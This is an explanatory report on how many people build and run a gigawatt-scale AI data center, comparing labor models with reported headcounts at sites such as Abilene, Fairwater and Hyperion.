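# The workforce needed to build and run a frontier-scale AI data center

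## What is built, who builds it, and how workers are counted

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models and then run them for users. Frontier-scale sites have enough chips to train the most capable models. They draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and the biggest draw more than a gigawatt. Thousands of people build a site, and a much smaller staff runs it afterwards. Utility engineers, permit officials and equipment makers also work on the project off site. How many people are involved in total, and how many of them could tell how large the site is and what it is for?

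Some proposals for international agreements on AI rely on workers, suppliers and utility staff to expose data centers that a state or company keeps hidden, so whether such an agreement could work depends partly on how many people know something about them. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that construction at this scale involves thousands of people from multiple organizations, and that vetting them all to prevent leaks is hard. Satellites can also find the buildings, but they often cannot show who uses the computers inside.

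### The parts of the site

Nearly everything on the site delivers electricity, uses it, or carries away the heat that it turns into. Most data centers buy their power from the local utility, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a primer for the US Congress. A developer can also sign a contract with a particular power plant, whose output still travels over the grid, or build a plant on or beside the site that feeds it directly, which engineers call "behind the meter". According to an industry database cited in the primer, about a quarter of planned US data center capacity is meant to use behind-the-meter power, though only about 2% of the announced behind-the-meter power was running by mid-2026. An on-site plant adds a power station's builders and operators to the project's headcount. It seldom replaces the utility altogether, because almost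 all such sites eventually connect to the grid, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits.

The grid connection ends at a substation, a yard of transformers that lower the voltage of the incoming line. Backup batteries carry the load for the short time before generators start. The generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the buildings. Plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 generators. The site's owner pays for this equipment and has to find people to maintain it, since the utility does not run it.

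The halls contain racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's standard AI rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI) and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center without AI. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water, which carries it to large chillers or cooling towers outdoors. The racks are also heavy. Goldman and Rapp (2026), in *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center powering the future*, note that the racks stand on concrete slabs, whereas older data centers had raised floors.

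A training site differs from a typical cloud data center in its network. A typical cloud data center runs many small, mostly unrelated jobs. For training, thousands of chips have to work on one job at once, so builders connect them all. At Fairwater, a site in Wisconsin, a single network joins hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025). Crews there put up more than 13,000 tons of steel, buried 120 miles of power cable and ran about 73 miles of pipe for three buildings with 1.2 million square feet under roof, according to the same page. The cable and pipe lengths are probably a better guide to where the labor goes than the floor area is.

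### The order of work

Before construction, a developer needs land and a source of power, then permits for the buildings, the grid connection, any on-site generation and the backup plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. Most sites need an air-quality permit because diesel generators pollute. Epoch AI finds these permits unusually informative because they give the number and capacity of the generators, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner. County officials may therefore know the planned size of the site before anyone has cleared the land.

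Construction starts with earthworks and foundations, then steel and roofs. Electrical crews then install the power equipment, mechanical crews the pipes and chillers, and other crews the network cabling. Commissioning comes next, which is the staged testing of power, cooling and controls under load. The trade magazine Mission Critical lists the usual levels. Level 0 is a review of the design against the owner's requirements, and at level 1 inspectors test equipment in the factory that made it. Level 2 covers setting the equipment in place, and level 3 covers switching on the power. At level 4 the team tests each system, and at level 5 it tests all the systems together. Some of the people who do this work never visit the site, because the early levels happen in design offices and factories.

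In its tracking of construction speeds, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. That period has to cover the interior work and the installation of the racks of chips and the network.

Each building on a campus goes through these stages separately. Ten buildings are planned for a site in Shackelford County, Texas, that is part of Stargate, the $500 billion building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, land clearing begins in August 2025, steel framing starts on the first building by January 2026, the first building goes into operation in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. The operation dates are estimates. For each building, Epoch AI adds six months for commissioning and installation to the completion date in a state filing. On this schedule, computers will run in some buildings for more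 than a year while crews are still fitting out others.

Because of that overlap, an electrician who finishes building 1 can move on to building 2, so a headcount for ten buildings need not include ten separate crews. The overlap also means that an operating site can have construction workers on it for years. Goldman and Rapp report that some experts consider AI data centers never really finished, because owners add phases and refit old halls.

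### The firms on the site, and the one that may be missing

A single company can fill most of the roles in building and running a data center. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes large companies that build, own and operate data centers for their own use, and others that rent space or equipment in a building run by a third party. Frontier projects commonly divide the roles among companies, and can involve many employers.

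The Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, involves several kinds of company. Related Digital is the developer, which assembles the land, permits, power and money. Oracle (2026) names funds affiliated with the investment firm Blackstone as a source of equity, so ownership of the project is divided. Walbridge is the general contractor. A general contractor runs the site day to day and hires subcontractors for the electrical, mechanical, concrete and steel work, and those subcontractors employ most of the construction workers. Equipment vendors make the chillers, generators and racks, and send their own field engineers to install and test them. DTE Energy, the local utility, supplies the electricity. Oracle will own the computers, which makes it the tenant, and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

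On-site power adds another employer. The Shackelford County campus will run on its own gas-fired plant, and Oracle (2025) lists two development partners for it, the data center company Vantage and the power company VoltaGrid.

The company whose models run on the chips may employ no one at the site. Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* explains that cloud computing lets AI developers use a data center remotely, so they need not own the building or the chips. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe builds, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. An early financing announcement from a law firm on the deal, Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025), connects the project with Stargate but identifies the tenant only as "a Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". A subcontractor's pipefitter has less information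 than Epoch AI, which studies these sites full time and says that it sometimes cannot tell who uses a data center or what share of it they use, because the rental deals are often secret.

### Three ways to count the workers

Reports about data centers count "workers" or "jobs" in different ways. Peak headcount is the largest number of workers on the site at one time. Cumulative headcount is the number of different people who have worked there. A person-year is the work one person does full time in a year, or 2,080 hours. *Interpreting JEDI Results*, a guide to job models from the US national laboratory NLR, also defines a job as 2,080 hours of work, so an engineer who spends three months on a project counts as a quarter of a job.

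Suppose a small data center takes two years to build. Four crews work on it, and halfway through the electrical work, half the electricians leave and new ones replace them.

| Crew | Months | Workers at one time | Person-years | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1–6 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Steel and roof | 7–12 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Electrical | 13–24 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Racks and testing | 19–24 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
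| Whole project | 1–24 | 500 at the peak | 600 | 1,000 |

The developer could justify announcing 500, 600 or 1,000 jobs. If no electrician had quit, the 1,000 figure would fall to 800 and the other two would not change.

The count of 1,000 people is the relevant one for who could know about a site, because an electrician who left in month 18 still remembers what was there. Labor models favor person-years because they measure effort, and *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses them in its forecast. Dividing person-years by the average stay in years gives the number of people. In the example, 600 person-years divided by an average stay of 0.6 years gives 1,000 people. If the average stay were half as long, the same amount of work would involve twice as many people.

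Long shifts have the opposite effect. Someone who works 60 hours a week all year puts in 1.5 person-years, so a site with heavy overtime needs fewer people than the same hours would require at a standard workweek.

Companies and reporters seldom give the cumulative figure. They mostly give a daily count, at or near the peak. When Crusoe (2025) announced new funding for Abilene, it put the workforce at approximately 3,000 people "daily". An Oracle executive, Souders (2026), wrote in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* of "up to 9,000 workers onsite to date", which is ambiguous because "up to" suggests a peak but "to date" suggests a running total. A reader who mistakes a daily count for a total will underestimate how many people have worked at the site, possibly by a lot.

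Job forecasts can instead overcount the workers who build a data center. The NLR models add three groups together: people who develop, build or run the project; people at its suppliers; and people whose jobs depend on what the first two groups spend, such as restaurant and hotel staff. The third group does not belong in a count of the people who built the data center.

### A reference campus of 1,000 megawatts

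Headcounts from different projects can be compared only if they are scaled to a common size. The reference campus here is a single site with 1,000 MW of facility power, which is all the electricity the site draws, including cooling and losses. That is roughly the load of 800,000 American homes. Such a campus would cost about $30 billion according to Epoch AI's cost model, and most of that would pay for computers made elsewhere by other workers. It would be large but no longer exceptional. Abilene's planned capacity is 1,200 MW, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

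Only part of the 1,000 MW, called the IT power, reaches the computers. Companies often quote IT power without saying so, which can make one site look a third smaller than another of the same size. For large modern sites, Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others, which would give the reference campus between about 710 and 830 MW for its computers. Lawson and colleagues estimate that computing equipment uses roughly half of a data center's electricity and cooling another 40%, but they describe data centers in general, and their share for computing looks too low for a new AI campus.

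The reference campus's computing capacity depends on its chips. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all the chips on a site and divides by the H100's figure, about 2 quadrillion. In Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, 824 MW of IT power supports about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At that ratio, the reference campus would hold about 0.9 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 350,000 to 400,000 actual chips in about 5,000 racks. With the newer Rubin chips that Epoch AI expects at Shackelford, the same 1,000 MW would support around 2 million H100-equivalents. The power lines, chillers and generators would be about the same size with either chip, so the number of people who build the campus should depend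 far more on its power capacity than on its computing capacity.

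## What labor models predict for one gigawatt

A labor model starts with a coefficient, the person-years of work that one megawatt of new capacity requires. Multiplying the coefficient by the project's size in megawatts gives the total person-years, and dividing that total by the length of the build in years gives the average headcount. The arithmetic is simple, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the coefficient.

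CSIS uses three coefficients in its forecast of the US need for skilled trades. They give these totals for the reference campus:

| Work | Person-years per MW | Person-years for 1,000 MW | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 5 | 5,000 | 10.4 million |
| New generation | 6 | 6,000 | 12.5 million |
| Transmission | 0.05 | 50 | 0.1 million |

The generation row applies in full only if someone builds new power plants for the whole load. A campus that buys power from existing plants needs none of that labor. If the developer puts a gas plant on the site, its builders work alongside the data center crews. If a utility builds the plant in another county, that labor is still needed, but the workers may not know which customer the plant is for.

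CSIS also estimates that a data center takes about 1,800 electrician-hours per MW to build, compared with 200 to 400 for an office building, and attributes the difference to dense racks and redundant power distribution. At that rate, the reference campus would need 1.8 million electrician-hours, about 17% of the data center labor.

CSIS does not specify whether its megawatts are facility power or IT power. The table assumes facility power. If CSIS meant IT power, the data center row would fall to about 3,600 to 4,200 person-years.

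### Where the coefficients come from

CSIS writes in its appendix that it "set" the three totals, and it cites no data for them. It used data only to divide each total among occupations. For generation and transmission, it took the shares from the NLR job models. NLR says the default values in those models come from interviews with power-plant developers and others in the industry. For data centers, CSIS used a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) table of occupations in nonresidential building construction. It then sorted the occupations into ten groups, such as electricians, pipefitters, laborers and supervisors, and chose the groups to cover about 90% of the hours on site.

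The electrician figure cannot have come straight from that table. Electricians make up only 1.53% of the industry's employees in the BLS data, and 1.53% of 5 person-years is about 160 hours, not 1,800. CSIS was probably right to depart from the table, which mainly covers general contractors, because most electricians work for electrical subcontractors, which federal statistics count as a different industry. But CSIS does not show how it arrived at 1,800. Its ten groups also don't match the source well. There is no separate group for carpenters, the largest trade in the BLS table at almost 14% of employees, or for the technicians who install servers and network equipment.

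The other assumptions in the CSIS forecast affect how much the country will build but don't change the labor needed for a single campus of a given size. CSIS expects data centers to use about 60% of their chips' capacity, rather than the 90% operators had hoped for, so it cuts its high forecast of new power generation by 2030 from 80 gigawatts to 50. In its three scenarios, the investment boom peaks in 2025, levels off in 2028, or lasts beyond 2030.

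The generation coefficient is easier to check, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published its own. EPA (2023) started from the number of people employed in each branch of the power industry in 2019, which was about 79,000 for efficient "combined cycle" gas plants. Construction accounted for 39% of that branch's spending, so EPA assigned 39% of the workers to construction. It then divided them by the 6.6 gigawatts that came online that year, which gives about 4,700 person-years per gigawatt. Simpler gas turbines need about 3,800, and EPA's 2025 values for wind and solar are about 8,800 and 9,200. These figures include some people in factories and offices, so the number on site is lower.

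CSIS's 6,000 therefore falls between the figures for gas and renewables, and is too high for a campus with its own gas plant. It is much too low for solar, because a solar farm's average output is far below its capacity. For this reason, NLR advises comparing plants by the energy they produce. In EPA's 2019 data, US solar farms produced about 22% of what they would have at full output all year. Matching a constant 1,000 MW over a year would take about 4,500 MW of panels, which would require roughly 42,000 person-years of work at EPA's rate, excluding batteries.

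The transmission coefficient is the least reliable of the three for a single site, because CSIS applies the same 0.05 whether the campus is next to a high-voltage line or a hundred miles from one.

### Estimates that start from hours

Two newer estimates, both from commercial research firms, suggest that 5 person-years per MW is too low. For the labor-data firm Chmura, YazdanPanah (2026) modeled a 64 MW building in *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn’t Power, It’s People*. YazdanPanah assumed 1.1 million hours of direct construction labor over 20 months, based on published benchmarks for a 60 MW facility. That is about 17,200 hours, or 8.3 person-years, per MW.

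The other newer estimate covers only the mechanical and electrical work inside a 50 MW liquid-cooled AI hall. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts that work at about 12,000 hours per MW, already more than the 10,400 that CSIS estimates for the whole data center. If both newer estimates are right, the earthworks and shell take about 5,000 hours per MW, which seems plausible. Souders reports nearly 20 million hours for Abilene by June 2026, or about 16,700 per MW of the campus's planned capacity.

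The reference campus would then need between 5,000 and 8,300 person-years for the data center alone, and the upper end looks more likely. These figures may be too high, partly because YazdanPanah modeled a single building, and crews that put up the same building ten times should get faster at it.

The estimates differ more on electrician hours than on total hours. Bontigui and colleagues attribute 30–40% of all construction hours to electricians, about twice the CSIS share. Even with the lower CSIS total, their share would mean 3.1 to 4.2 million electrician-hours for the reference campus, compared with 1.8 million using the CSIS share.

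### From person-years to people on site

A project that needs 5,000 person-years of labor employs an average of about 3,300 full-time workers if it takes 18 months (5,000 ÷ 1.5), and about 1,700 if it takes 36. The peak is higher than the average because fitting out the halls takes many more people than clearing land. YazdanPanah estimates an average of 317 workers and a peak of about 750, a ratio of roughly 2.4, and the table below assumes the same ratio for the whole campus.

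| Estimate for 1,000 MW | Person-years | 18 months: average | 18 months: peak | 36 months: average | 36 months: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, data center only | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,000 | 1,700 | 4,000 |
| YazdanPanah's rate, data center only | 8,300 | 5,500 | 13,200 | 2,800 | 6,600 |
| CSIS, with an on-site power plant | 11,000 | 7,300 | 17,600 | 3,700 | 8,800 |

The 18-month columns describe an extreme case. According to Bontigui and colleagues, a conventional 50 MW building takes 18 to 24 months from groundbreaking until it is ready for computers. To finish 1,000 MW in 18 months, a developer would have to start every building at once and keep them all on the fastest schedule. The last row is probably also too high, because the power plant and data center workforces need not peak in the same month.

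Staggering the buildings lowers the peak workforce. Suppose that each building takes 18 months and that the developer spreads the starts evenly over the first 18 months of a 36-month project. In month 18, the first building is nearly finished, the last is just starting, and the others are at stages in between. Using the CSIS coefficient, the workforce on site then peaks at about 3,300 people, which is twice the 36-month average instead of 2.4 times. Spreading the same work over five years would lower the peak further.

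Some published figures for peak headcount make sense only for slow builds. YazdanPanah quotes an unnamed workforce study that found a peak of 0.7 to 2.0 workers per MW, whereas the 64 MW example in the same article has almost 12. At 2.0 per MW, that building would peak at 128 workers, who would put in less than half of the 1.1 million hours even if they all worked full time for the entire 20 months. A 1,000 MW campus could peak at 2,000 workers, but with 5,000 person-years of work and a peak 2.4 times the average headcount, it would take six years to build.

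Six years is not unusual for an ordinary data center campus. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 study by the state legislature's audit commission, estimates that a building takes 12 to 18 months to construct and a campus takes five years or more. Industry representatives told the commission that about 1,500 workers are on site when work on one building peaks. That is twice YazdanPanah's peak, but JLARC doesn't give the building's capacity in megawatts. Three such buildings peaking at the same time would need 4,500 workers, and ten would need 15,000. CURT (2026), a group of companies that commission large construction projects, puts the average for a "major" data center project at 2,000 to 3,000 construction jobs. It gives neither the project's size nor a definition of a job, so its figure is compatible with almost any of the estimates above.

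### Why impact studies give the wrong number

Economic-impact studies produce much larger job totals, which often appear in public debate. These studies add up the same three groups of jobs as the NLR job models. NREL, as NLR was formerly called, labels the groups "direct" (the project itself), "indirect" (its suppliers) and "induced" (jobs that depend on spending by the first two groups).

For JLARC, researchers at the University of Virginia estimated that data center construction supported 59,000 jobs a year in the state. Of these, 28,000 were construction workers and 7,000 made or installed IT equipment. The remaining 24,000 worked at materials suppliers and at businesses such as restaurants and shops. A George Mason University brief (2026) describes the 59,000 as people whom data center construction employs "in genuine, well-paid trades", but fewer than half were construction workers.

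Subtracting the induced jobs would not solve the problem, because the indirect group also includes people who know nothing about the project. An engineer who designs switchgear for a named campus is in it, but so is a quarry worker whose gravel goes to twenty building sites. The total also leaves out many people who work on the project. JLARC's estimate covers jobs in Virginia, but IT and mechanical equipment takes 68% of data center investment in the state, and most of that money goes to companies elsewhere. The 59,000 therefore excludes most of the people who assemble the servers.

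Even the direct job figures are a doubtful measure of labor per megawatt. According to JLARC, Virginia's data centers use about 5,050 MW, and builders added a little over a quarter of the floor area in 2022 and 2023. If power is proportional to floor area, that is around 630 MW a year, and 28,000 construction workers would mean about 44 person-years per MW, nearly nine times the CSIS coefficient. Part of the gap arises because many of the workers were on buildings that opened later and newer halls use more power per square foot. The rest may come from converting spending into jobs. EPA's ratio for power construction is 3.6 employees per million dollars, which would give 53 workers per MW at the $14.6 million per MW that Bontigui and colleagues estimate for a conventional AI hall. Much of that money buys transformers, chillers and other equipment, and the labor needed to install equipment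 does not rise in proportion to its price.

### Overtime, turnover and factory-built modules

The models are good enough to show that building a gigawatt campus takes thousands of person-years and that halving the schedule doubles the average headcount. They are much less useful for estimating how many different people work on the project.

Overtime reduces the number of workers needed, and JLARC notes that data center construction workers often work more than 40 hours a week. At 60 hours, the 18-month build with the CSIS coefficient needs an average of 2,200 people instead of 3,300. Bontigui and colleagues seem to assume long weeks in estimating that a 50 MW hall needs about 300 craft workers at its peak. They expect the hall's 600,000 hours of mechanical and electrical work to take 7 to 11 months. Unless the true peak is above 300, workers would have to average 42 to 66 hours a week, even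 if all 300 started on the first day.

Turnover has a larger effect, in the opposite direction. If the average worker stays a year and works standard hours, 5,000 person-years requires 5,000 different people. An average stay of six months raises that to 10,000, and three months to 20,000. At YazdanPanah's rate, the same three cases give about 8,300, 16,500 and 33,000. The coefficients don't include length of stay, so it has to be taken from payroll or badge records, or guessed.

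Factory-built modules reduce the hours of on-site work needed per MW. Contractors increasingly order electrical rooms and cooling equipment as finished units, which crews lift into place and connect. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that moving as much mechanical and electrical work as possible into factories cuts the hours on site from 12,000 per MW to 4,500, and the hours of licensed electricians by about 85%. At the reference campus, that would eliminate 7.5 million hours, or 3,600 person-years, of on-site work. At Abilene, equipment arrived on ready-made frames, and BD+C's *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry* credits this with reducing the work on site without raising the peak headcount. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* recommends off-site fabrication as the most effective near-term response to the shortage of skilled workers, so the share of work done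 off site will probably grow.

Moving work from the site to factories reduces the total labor needed, because factories are more productive. The remaining work shifts to factory workers, who may build modules for several customers. A model with one fixed labor coefficient per megawatt would produce the same estimate for a campus assembled from modules as for one wired by hand, though the number of people on site could differ by half.

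## Construction headcounts reported from actual sites

Testing a labor model requires a site with published figures for both power capacity and hours worked. Stargate's first campus in Abilene, Texas, is the best case because Oracle has released totals for both hours and people. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the clearest count of how many different people worked on it. For most other sites, the public numbers are daily counts or forecasts.

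### How the Abilene workforce grew

Crusoe began building at Abilene in June 2024. In January 2025 it told Bloomberg that over 1,000 construction workers were on the site. In March, Crusoe (2025) reported about 2,000 people on site each day and expected nearly 5,000 later. The daily number had passed 3,000 by mid-2025, according to AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*.

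Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) reports more than 5,600 construction workers on the site every day, which is higher than the forecast. The page has two dates, August 2025 and April 2026, and the figure could be from either. A journalist quoted by the trade site Construction Owners estimated 6,000, "give or take", and added that the number fluctuates.

Two more headcounts, both from Oracle, came out on June 25, 2026. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026), a TIME investigation of worker safety, cites Oracle as saying that some 8,000 people had worked 20 million hours at the first Abilene campus. Oracle's reply to the investigation, by Souders, gives almost the same number of hours but "up to 9,000 workers".

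The 20 million hours look credible because they fit the daily counts. Linear interpolation between those counts gives roughly 84,000 worker-months from June 2024 to June 2026 if the 5,600 figure dates from August 2025, and 71,000 if it dates from April 2026. That implies 55 to 65 hours per worker per week. One Abilene electrician told Chow that he worked 60-hour weeks, and an electricians' organizer in Virginia said that such weeks are now common on data center jobs. The check is not fully independent, since Crusoe and Oracle are partners in the project, but they published the numbers at different times and for different purposes.

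The headcount is harder to interpret. If 8,000 is a cumulative figure, each person worked 2,500 hours on average, about 14 months at 40 hours a week or just under 10 months at 60. That is a long stay on a site that was only two years old. It would also mean that almost 6,000 of the 8,000 were on site on the busiest day, and only about 2,000 others worked there at any other time. That seems too few, because the crews that pour foundations and put up steel mostly finish before the electricians reach full strength, and some people always quit. Work on Abilene's eight buildings was staggered, so many workers could move from one building to the next, but that probably doesn't fully explain such low turnover.

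Oracle may instead have meant the largest number of workers on site at once, at least for the 9,000 figure. Twenty million hours over two years, at 60 hours a week per worker, is an average of 3,200 workers. A peak of 9,000 would be 2.8 times that average, compared with 2.4 times in YazdanPanah's model. Such a peak is possible, though none of the daily counts is close to it. Either way, at least 8,000 different people had worked at Abilene by June 2026, because the total number who have worked there can't be smaller than the peak.

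The total may leave out some people who entered the site. Chow's article describes a truck driver who was hurt delivering a concrete box of electrical components to the city's second Stargate site and has returned several times since. Another driver, who brought concrete to the first campus, is suing one of its lead contractors. Oracle does not say whether "workers" includes drivers. One electrician also alleged that undocumented people worked at the site. Crusoe denies this, but payroll counts would also miss anyone working off the books.

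Subcontracting makes the total hard to check. At Abilene, three prime contractors report directly to Crusoe: DPR Construction, the electrical firm Rosendin and the mechanical firm Southland. Federal safety files that Chow obtained list smaller firms below them, including a glass company and a contractor whose employee was insulating pipes. A complete headcount would require records from every one of these employers. Rosendin's president told the trade publisher ACP that his company alone had peaked at about 1,800 craft workers at Abilene, nearly a third of Crusoe's 5,600.

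### Fairwater, Hyperion and the forecasts

Microsoft finished the first Fairwater facility in spring 2026. Nearly 10,000 construction workers worked on it over two years, according to Microsoft (2026). Unlike Oracle's figure, this is clearly a cumulative count. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*, published when the building was in its final phases, gives the daily peak as more than 3,000, about a third of the total.

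If Fairwater had kept its peak of 3,000 people on site every day for the whole two years, its 10,000 workers would have averaged 7.2 months each. The actual average must be shorter because no site runs at its peak from start to finish. Applying YazdanPanah's ratio of peak to average headcount lowers it to three months. Fairwater therefore had much faster turnover than Abilene would have had if 8,000 were its cumulative total.

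*Data Center Development* (2025), a fact sheet from the local business group KABA, claims a higher peak of 4,000 to 5,000 construction jobs for the same project. Microsoft's own figure is more reliable because the company knows how many people its contractors employed and had no obvious motive to understate the number, though "more than 3,000" allows for a somewhat higher peak.

The Fairwater workforce came through several layers of contractors. Mandala's *Demonstrating the local benefits of AI infrastructure in Wisconsin* (2026), a study that Microsoft commissioned, follows one chain from Microsoft to the managing contractor, Walsh, then to Boldt, which did the concrete and steel, and then to LaForce, which supplied the doors. Boldt had 150 people installing steel and 50 on foundations. Gurtz Electric had more than 300 electricians in one of the site's buildings. These crews are large for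 regional firms but together make up only about 5% of the 10,000.

In Louisiana, Meta is building Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028, or roughly 2,000 MW of facility power. Louisiana Economic Development's announcement, *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, forecast a peak of 5,000 construction workers. A year into construction, Meta's *One Year In* (2025) reported that the project had "supported 3,700 construction workers" to date and would reach 5,000 by June 2026. The 3,700 could be the number on site each day or the total since construction began. Independent evidence is limited. Goldman (2026) watched a local couple prepare over 1,600 tacos for the crews, enough for more than 500 people at three tacos each.

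Meta later enlarged the plan from 4 million to nearly 10 million square feet, with 5 gigawatts of IT power. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* reports an increase in construction jobs to 7,500. The planned floor area grew to about 2.5 times its original size but the workforce to only 1.5 times, presumably because Meta will spread the extra buildings over more years and reuse the same crews.

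Forecasts for other large sites are similar in scale. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects over 6,000 construction jobs at the peak for a 2-gigawatt project in Pecos, Texas, and Meta more than 4,000 in El Paso. IUOE Local 841, a heavy-equipment operators' union local, cites public reports of 2,750 to 3,000 at an Indiana site reportedly for Google. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI estimated in a 2024 policy proposal that a 5-gigawatt campus would create 14,000 construction jobs, or 2,800 per gigawatt. Daily counts at Abilene were about 4,700 to 5,000 per gigawatt, so OpenAI's forecast was low if it referred to a peak.

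| Site and facility power | Date | Headcount | Kind of count | Hours | Source | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, 1,200 MW | Jan 2025 | over 1,000 | on site | – | Crusoe, in Bloomberg | Up: the project has a large local tax discount to justify |
| Abilene | Mar 2025 | about 2,000 | daily | – | Crusoe | Up: same reason |
| Abilene | Aug 2025 or Apr 2026 | over 5,600 | daily | – | Crusoe | Up: same reason |
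| Abilene | Jun 2026 | some 8,000 | reads as cumulative | 20 million | Oracle, in Chow | Up on hours: more hours mean a lower injury rate |
| Abilene | Jun 2026 | up to 9,000 | unclear | nearly 20 million | Souders | Up on hours: same reason |
| Fairwater, first facility, about 440 MW | final phases | over 3,000 | daily peak | – | Microsoft | Up: local goodwill |
| Fairwater, first facility | Jun 2026, complete | nearly 10,000 | cumulative | – | Microsoft | Up: local goodwill |
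| Fairwater | 2025 | 4,000–5,000 | claimed peak | – | KABA | Up: promotes local development |
| Hyperion, about 2,000 MW | Dec 2025, under way | 3,700 | unclear | – | Meta | Up: local goodwill |
| Hyperion, enlarged to about 6,000 MW | 2026, forecast | 7,500 | construction jobs | – | Louisiana Economic Development | Up: recruited the project |
| Pecos, 2,000 MW | 2026, forecast | over 6,000 | peak | – | Microsoft, in Skinner | Up: seeks local support |
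| Sullivan County, Indiana, power not given | forecast | 2,750–3,000 | peak | – | IUOE Local 841 | Up: wants a bigger share of the jobs for members |

Abilene's 1,200 MW is an estimate of facility power. The table's facility power figures for Fairwater and Hyperion are IT power multiplied by 1.2. The IT power of Fairwater's first building, 369 MW, comes from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

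Almost everyone who reported a headcount in the table had a reason to round up. A larger workforce helps a developer defend a tax break and a state agency defend its courting of the project. Bloomberg reports that the Abilene developers have an 85% discount on property tax. Oracle has a different motive. It says Abilene's injury rate is about 2.5 times lower than the industry's, and a high total for hours supports that claim because the rate is injuries divided by hours. Oracle declined to give TIME the underlying data. A company that wanted to hide a site would have a reason to round down, but none of these numbers come from such a company.

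The table doesn't include the two largest operating sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which are Project Rainier's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 MW of IT power) and xAI's Colossus 2 (946 MW). Epoch AI estimates their power but not their workforce. All the sites in the table are in the United States. Wages, working hours and the use of factory-built parts differ elsewhere, so a campus of the same size in another country could need a very different workforce.

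### A Texas estimate that belongs to another project

A much-quoted estimate for Microsoft's data centers in Texas gives 11.8 million work hours and 2,892 jobs at the peak. Readers could easily mistake it for a forecast for Abilene because it appears in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s $100 Billion Stargate Data Center in Texas*. Gizmodo drew on Bloomberg, which attributes a figure of nearly 3,000 construction jobs to a report that Microsoft published in April 2024.

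Microsoft has since cut the estimate by about half. Its Texas fact sheet (Microsoft, 2025) lists 6.1 million labor hours and 1,490 jobs at the peak for new data centers in the San Antonio area. Neither version gives capacity in megawatts, so neither can be used to test a labor model.

The "peak" job figures may also be averages, in which case the real peaks would be higher. The older Texas estimate works out to 4,080 hours per job and the newer one to 4,094. The equivalent sheet for Wisconsin, also Microsoft (2025), forecasts 12.1 million hours and 2,960 jobs, or 4,088 hours per job. Construction projects of different sizes in different states are unlikely to produce nearly the same ratio by chance, so Microsoft probably calculates one number from the other. Since 4,090 hours is about two years of full-time work, the "peak" may just be the total hours spread evenly over two years.

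The Wisconsin forecast is not enough to calculate the labor per megawatt either, because it covers "the new datacenters" without specifying how many. Twelve million hours would be about 27,000 hours per MW if they all went into Fairwater's first building, and about 14,000 if they covered the first two.

### Testing the models against Abilene

Abilene's 16,700 hours per MW are about 8 person-years. At CSIS's rate of 5 person-years per MW, the campus would have taken 12.5 million hours instead of 20 million. The gap is wider if CSIS meant IT power, because Abilene took more than 24,000 hours, or almost 12 person-years, for each of its 824 MW of IT power.

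The gas plant may account for part of the gap. The supercomputing engineer Lockwood notes a January 2025 application to build a 360.5 MW plant at the site. Building it would take 2.9 million hours of labor at EPA's rate for simple gas turbines, or 4.5 million at CSIS's rate for new generation. If Oracle's total includes the plant, those hours explain 40% to 60% of the gap. The true share is probably lower, because EPA's rate includes off-site labor and Crusoe plans to use the turbines as backup in place of the diesel generators that other data centers have to install.

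Overtime is a weak explanation for the gap because it adds to total labor hours only to the extent that tired crews work more slowly. It could account for the gap if CSIS's person-year means one worker on site for a calendar year. At 60 hours a week, 5 such years are 15,600 hours, close to the Abilene figure. But labor models normally use 2,080 hours for a person-year, so this reading is unlikely.

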